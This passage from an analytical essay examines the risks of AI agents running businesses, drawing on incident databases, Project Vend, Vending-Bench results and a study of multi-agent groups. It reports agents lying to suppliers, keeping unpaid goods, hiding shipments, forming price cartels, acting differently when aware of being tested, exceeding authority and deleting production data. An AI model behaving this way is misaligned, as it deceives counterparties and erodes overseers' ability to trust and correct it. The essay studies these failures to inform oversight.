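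The incident closest to a purchasing error was a small one in May 2026. Someone asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist network, and gave it direct access to an Amazon cloud account with no spending limit. The agent rented five large servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894, and the owner asked the hobbyists for donations.

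The agent's error was to buy far more than the task required, at Amazon's usual prices. A stock-ordering program might make the same error. The original bill was more than half the cash that the median small American business held in 2015. A bank would barely notice a loss of that size, but it could leave a small shop unable to pay its suppliers, and the shop might not get a discount afterwards.

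### How good is the incident data?

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the times agents did similar work without trouble. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million working sessions, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells products that protect companies from their agents, so it benefits if the danger looks large.

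To show that agents are riskier than what they replace, researchers would also need the incident rate for scripts and human engineers doing the same work with the same access. The AWS outage of October 2025 and the deletion at GitLab would both count toward that rate, but a collection that accepts only AI incidents leaves them out.

Publicity distorts the sample further. Lemkin and Crane are founders who could post about their losses without asking permission, and complaining publicly may have helped them get a quick response from their suppliers. A large company has to consider legal risk and its share price before it discloses an incident. A newspaper made the AWS case public, and the financial company in Mandiant's report is still anonymous. Small firms are therefore probably overrepresented among the detailed accounts, which makes it hard to tell whether they have more incidents or just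 report them more often.

The databases also contain mistakes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered his data. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, which was a fair description only until the data was recovered. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS reproduces a press report that dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday.

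Counting articles instead of incidents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Churchill's account of the ledger agent relies on Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which relies on Mandiant's report. All three describe the same incident, and Churchill and Pogorelec add no independent confirmation.

Surveys and consultants' reports have other problems. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,625 technology and security leaders. The survey measures opinions about risk, not losses, and Rubrik sells data recovery tools. *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System*, by the risk consultancy Kroll, argues that agents create a new category of risk that companies' usual methods cannot capture. Its two examples from 2025 are a hacking campaign that used AI and a security hole in an AI assistant. Both concern attackers,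 so they are weak evidence that agents pose a new kind of risk when nobody is attacking them. The March 2026 edition of Mandiant's report takes nearly the opposite view of attacks, finding that the most pressing problems were rarely new types of attack specific to AI.

A firm can collect better figures on its own agents by recording every run and every action that a limit blocks, but it should be careful about relying on a clean record. After n similar, independent runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, which for an agent that runs 100 times a day would mean an incident every day on average. The firm would therefore need thousands of clean runs before the record alone justified removing a limit.

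## Do more capable agents need less supervision?

A better model gives a firm a reason to relax its supervision without waiting for thousands of error-free runs. If errors become rarer and nothing else changes, the firm can check less of the agent's work and still lose less money. The opposing argument is that managers usually give a better agent larger tasks and watch it less closely, so the errors that remain cost more.

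### When delegation grows faster than accuracy

The formula for the loss from a run of bad decisions applies once the run has started. To find the expected loss, a firm also has to multiply by the chance that one starts:

expected loss = chance of a run × harm per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each month of starting a run that costs $100,000 before anyone stops it. The expected loss is $2,000 a month. A new model halves the chance to 1%, and managers respond by tripling the value at stake to $300,000. The expected loss rises by 50%, to $3,000 a month. If staff also take twice as long to stop a run because they are watching less, the expected loss doubles to $6,000.

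The expected loss doesn't show whether a fragile firm could survive the actual loss. A firm with $250,000 of capital could survive the $100,000 loss but not the $300,000 one. Even if the new model cut the monthly chance of a loss to 0.2% and the expected loss to $600, the firm would have replaced a loss it could survive with one that would ruin it.

Managers need not be careless for this to happen. Suppose a person costs $10 per task, and the firm delegates every task on which the agent's expected loss is below $10. At an error rate of 2%, it delegates tasks in which an error costs up to $500. At 1%, the ceiling is $1,000. If the firm has one task for each dollar of possible harm, the totals are roughly:

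| Error rate | Tasks delegated | Largest single loss | Expected losses | Wages saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | $500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The firm's net gain doubles, so it is right to delegate more. But its losses from errors also double, as does the largest single loss. This happens only if the firm has riskier work left to delegate. A shop whose agent already sets every price would benefit from the lower error rate without taking on riskier work.

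There is some evidence that people relax as AI improves. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application when their AI was more accurate. It is harder to establish how much more money firms risk after an upgrade, and the best-documented attempts to let agents run a business are small experiments.

### Project Vend

*Project Vend* describes how the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI testing company, restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

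The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was bad at pricing. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. On a $3 drink that cost the shop $2.40, the discount turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. The agent announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but resumed within days.

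The shop lost money, with the steepest drop after the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes. For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never established what triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that December that the business did better in its second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still needed a person to pay for purchases. Anthropic also made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and counted this among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

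Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The "CEO" approved 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

Staff still had to step in to protect the business from some of its decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the system in their newsroom. An agent with $1,000 went broke there after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according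 to Futurism.

Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures during the same period, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better model. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic noticed that its employees had mostly stopped trying to trick the agent and that an AI-run shop had come to seem normal. These employees were testing the agent rather than supervising it, but supervisors of a system that usually works could lose interest in the same way.

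### Vending-Bench

Simulations let researchers repeat the same test with each new model. Andon Labs published the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In one run, the agent acted as though a delivery had arrived when it had not, decided to close the business, and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

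The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, also gives the agent $500 to start with and lasts a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its money, finishing with an average of $35. A few months later, Grok 4.7 reached $10,537.

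Higher scores did not reliably come with better conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September, including some from the "arena", where several agents run competing machines at one location:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
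| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

Each average covers only five or six runs. Andon Labs put the spread at $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra (7% of its average) and $2,094 for Opus 5 (19%). Agents' results in the beer game also varied between identical runs. Even the best average is only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs once estimated a good strategy could earn.

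The test also gives an idea of what supervision would cost. A simulated year produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and GPT-6 Sol's computing costs $104. If a person earning $30 an hour spent one minute on each message, checking them all would take 50 to 100 hours and cost $1,500 to $3,000. That is 14 to 29 times the agent's computing cost and 11 to 22% of its profit. A firm that wanted to keep most of the savings would have to choose which messages to check.

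#### Lies and price-fixing

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, paid $1.35 for a can of soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

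The conduct of Anthropic's models has both improved and worsened across releases. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 deceived less than its predecessors but also earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive negotiation. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game that summer, but Opus 5.5 later considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol but was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

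Agents sometimes broke their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on prices, even if one of them later cheats. A firm can also run this risk without using a language model. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which simpler pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German gasoline stations.

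A manager who watched only the bank balance would miss most of this, because a discount won by lying looks like good purchasing. The instructions also encourage lying, since they include the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance." The lies therefore show what these models may do when profit is their only stated goal. A company could add a code of conduct, but managers sometimes give people similarly narrow goals, as Zillow did with its purchase targets. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score without lying, so dishonesty was not necessary to do well.

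#### Models that recognize the test

Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the model knew it was in a test and recalled details of the paper describing the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. The low score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real machine.

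The same problem affects tests of conduct. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction, cheema argues. An agent might behave better because it suspects somebody is watching, or worse because it believes no real customer will suffer.

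### Shops with real money

Andon Labs has since given agents real businesses to run. In Stockholm, it gave an agent called Mona a café, a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was favorable but covered only the first two weeks. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna manages a shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local report from September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

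Luna also manages people, and in August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Many managers would have dismissed the worker sooner. But an employer that enforces a rule only when somebody remembers it may treat two employees differently for the same conduct, which is hard to defend if one of them sues.

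Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to earn real profits. The 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales between them and lost a combined $2,742, and none had made a profit. New businesses often spend money before they sell anything, so these early losses don't show that the businesses will fail. But the results show that scoring well with simulated customers is far from finding real ones. The losses averaged only $183 per business, so continuing the experiment was affordable.

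### Why groups of agents drop constraints

Larger tasks often go to several agents, each with a different role. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether such a group behaves as well as one agent using the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a business proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalized a company. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits. It was based on the case of Countrywide, a mortgage lender whose lending in pursuit of higher profits led to a $335 million discrimination settlement. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a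 life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Shen and colleagues ran each proposal task 15 times and each software task 50 times. They scored every result from 0 to 1 for effectiveness and for ethics. For proposals, the ethics score measured how well the result followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and for software it measured how few false articles or missed sepsis cases there were. The table shows the groups' average score minus the single agents':

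| | Opus 4.1, effectiveness | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, effectiveness | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, groups of agents were more effective and less ethical than single agents on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused more of the proposal tasks, but that explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from groups also scored the groups' work lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

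The transcripts suggest that this happened because a manager agent split the job into parts and each worker saw only its own part. A worker asked for financial projections did not consider whether the plan was legal or fair, while a single agent saw the whole plan and always did. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a prediction model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but groups almost always left the safeguards out.

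Some agents raised objections, but other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run, an agent that had built a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan that maximized false stories. As with Citigroup's basket order, checking each part is not enough. A firm can instead apply the constraint to the finished product, with a program that blocks known false articles regardless of which agent chose them.

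Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and groups on proposals and sepsis treatment, which supports the view that better models need less supervision. On news recommendations, it improved the ethics of both by the same amount, so the gap did not narrow. The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1's single agents also scored low on ethics and groups using GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails correctly. These models are now old, and the results do not show how groups of today's models behave. A firm could test its own work by giving the same task to one agent and to a group, then checking which rules each result breaks.

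### Real customers, staff and auditors

A real business faces consequences that may not show up in a final bank balance. A customer who is refused a refund can ask the card company to reverse the payment or go to a tribunal, as Air Canada's passenger did. A supplier that learns it was lied to can demand cash in advance. Price-fixing can bring fines many times larger than a vending machine's profits, and it may be discovered long after the agent has reported a profitable year.

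A real firm can look for misconduct in ways the simulated company did not. An auditor who compared deliveries with payments could find goods that GPT-6 Sol had kept without paying for. Agents also leave an unusually complete record. Grok 4.7's own notes described its practice of hiding duplicate shipments, and few dishonest managers would keep such a record. A simple program could compare every price an agent claims to pay with the latest invoice, at far less cost than having a person read 6,000 messages, but it would find only the kinds of lies its designers had thought of.

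The samples are too small to justify removing such checks. Opus 5.5 joined no cartel in four arena games, but its true rate could be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. It does seem less prone to collusion than Opus 5, which joined a cartel in all six of its games. If the two were equally prone, a result like this would arise by chance only about once in 210 times. But they played against different rivals, which may explain part of the difference.

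A firm can raise the amount an agent may put at risk as the agent builds a record in the firm's own work. Suppose the firm accepts an expected loss of $10 per run. After 300 clean runs, when the true error rate could still be about 1%, it could allow the agent to put $1,000 at risk. After 3,000 clean runs, it could allow $10,000, provided it could survive losing that much. When the firm installs a new model, it should return to the lower limit and start counting again, because the old record comes from a different agent.
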